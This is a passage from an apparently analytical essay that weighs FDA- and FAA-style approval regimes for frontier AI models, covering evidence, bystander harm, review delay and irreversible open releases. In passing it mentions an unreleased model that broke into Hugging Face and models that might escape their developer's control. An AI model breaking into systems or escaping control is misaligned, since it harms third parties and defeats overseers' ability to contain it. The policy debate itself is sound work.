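Hinton's demand for good statistical evidence could therefore improve the evidence on refusals and common errors, but the largest risk would still be a matter of judgement. Benefits are also hard to measure. A cancer trial can count months of survival, but there is no common unit for comparing faster programming with a correct answer about a rash. Sexton avoids this problem by asking only whether a model is safe, but his reviewers would then have no stated way to approve a moderately risky model that did a great deal of good.

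Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that approval regulation would be a poor fit for frontier AI if applied without changes. They said that the product is hard to define, that its harms are too uncertain to be given probabilities, and that its risks spread from one person to another. They did not rule out approval, and thought regulators could learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

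### Harm to people who never used the product

A patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to benefit from it and can decline it, but people harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital may never have used the model. The FDA's system deals less well with harms to people other than the patient. For example, opioid painkillers relieved pain in trials, but many pills reached people who had no prescription, and a trial that follows patients doesn't count harm to those people.

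This weakness in the analogy is also an argument for a public authority. A doctor and an informed patient could, in principle, weigh a drug's risks without the FDA, but a bystander has no say and needs someone else to refuse the risk for them. The case for an outside judge is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs, although the judge would have less reliable evidence to use.

Aircraft may be a better comparison, since people under a flight path haven't consented to the risk either. Salvador bases his scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer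 could deploy it.

Salvador supports this with the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people. It also excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified after delegating much of the work to Boeing. The long-term record is still excellent, but aviation regulators can draw on engineers who know a good deal about why wings break. Salvador acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model, or reliable experiments to test them, and he counts this among the main obstacles to his scheme.

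His idea of starting oversight before release is harder to fault. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval, just as they need it for rocket launches. An authority that examined only finished products would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Under drug law, the FDA can likewise stop a trial before the first patient takes a dose.

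*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be legally and constitutionally sound in the United States, partly because Congress could delegate detailed and flexible rule-making to an agency. Such a law would answer doubts about whether Commerce had the power to recall Fable 5, but Congress would have to pass it first.

### Delay and wrongful release

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI," three weeks after the administration had required Anthropic to get a licence. He argued that a central agency would slow progress by making developers hire "a team of lawyers" before each release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

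Krishnan's worry about delay is reasonable, and it applies more to AI than to drugs. A good drug may be useful for decades, so ten months of review takes away a small part of its value, but a leading AI model may be out of date in a year.

If a better model replaces the invented release, with its $5bn of benefit and possible $400bn of harm, after a year, each day of delay permanently loses some of the benefit. A 30-day review then costs about $410m and a ten-month review about $4.2bn. If good releases carry a 0.5% chance of the harm and bad ones 2%, each good release is worth $3bn to society on average, and each bad one costs it $3bn. A 30-day review that caught every bad release would be worthwhile if more than about one release in eight was bad. For a ten-month review to be worthwhile, at least half would have to be bad.

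Advocates of approval can reply that most of the work can be done before the model is finished. Under Salvador's scheme, the regulator would agree on the tests during training, and under Sexton's, trusted users would get the model before everyone else. The FDA similarly lets some seriously ill patients take drugs it hasn't yet approved. The cost of a review also matters less to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one model, and a computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, though Salvador admits that it might also cover some safe models.

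Critics can answer that a regulator afraid of blame will fall behind schedule. Sexton concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Deadlines help, but they put pressure on reviewers. The accelerated route was a response to complaints about slow approval, and aducanumab reached the market through it.

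Another objection concerns foreign competitors. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, warned in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Görgen. An American authority could ban the sale of such a model in the United States but could not keep it from an attacker abroad. This reduces the benefit of holding back an American model with the same abilities, but it is not a reason to release one that is considerably more dangerous or that might escape its developer's control.

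The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a regulator can correct them. A regulator that wrongly holds back a model can approve it the next month. One that wrongly approves a model can order the company to switch it off if it runs on the company's servers, as Commerce did with Fable 5, but cannot undo the release of an open model.
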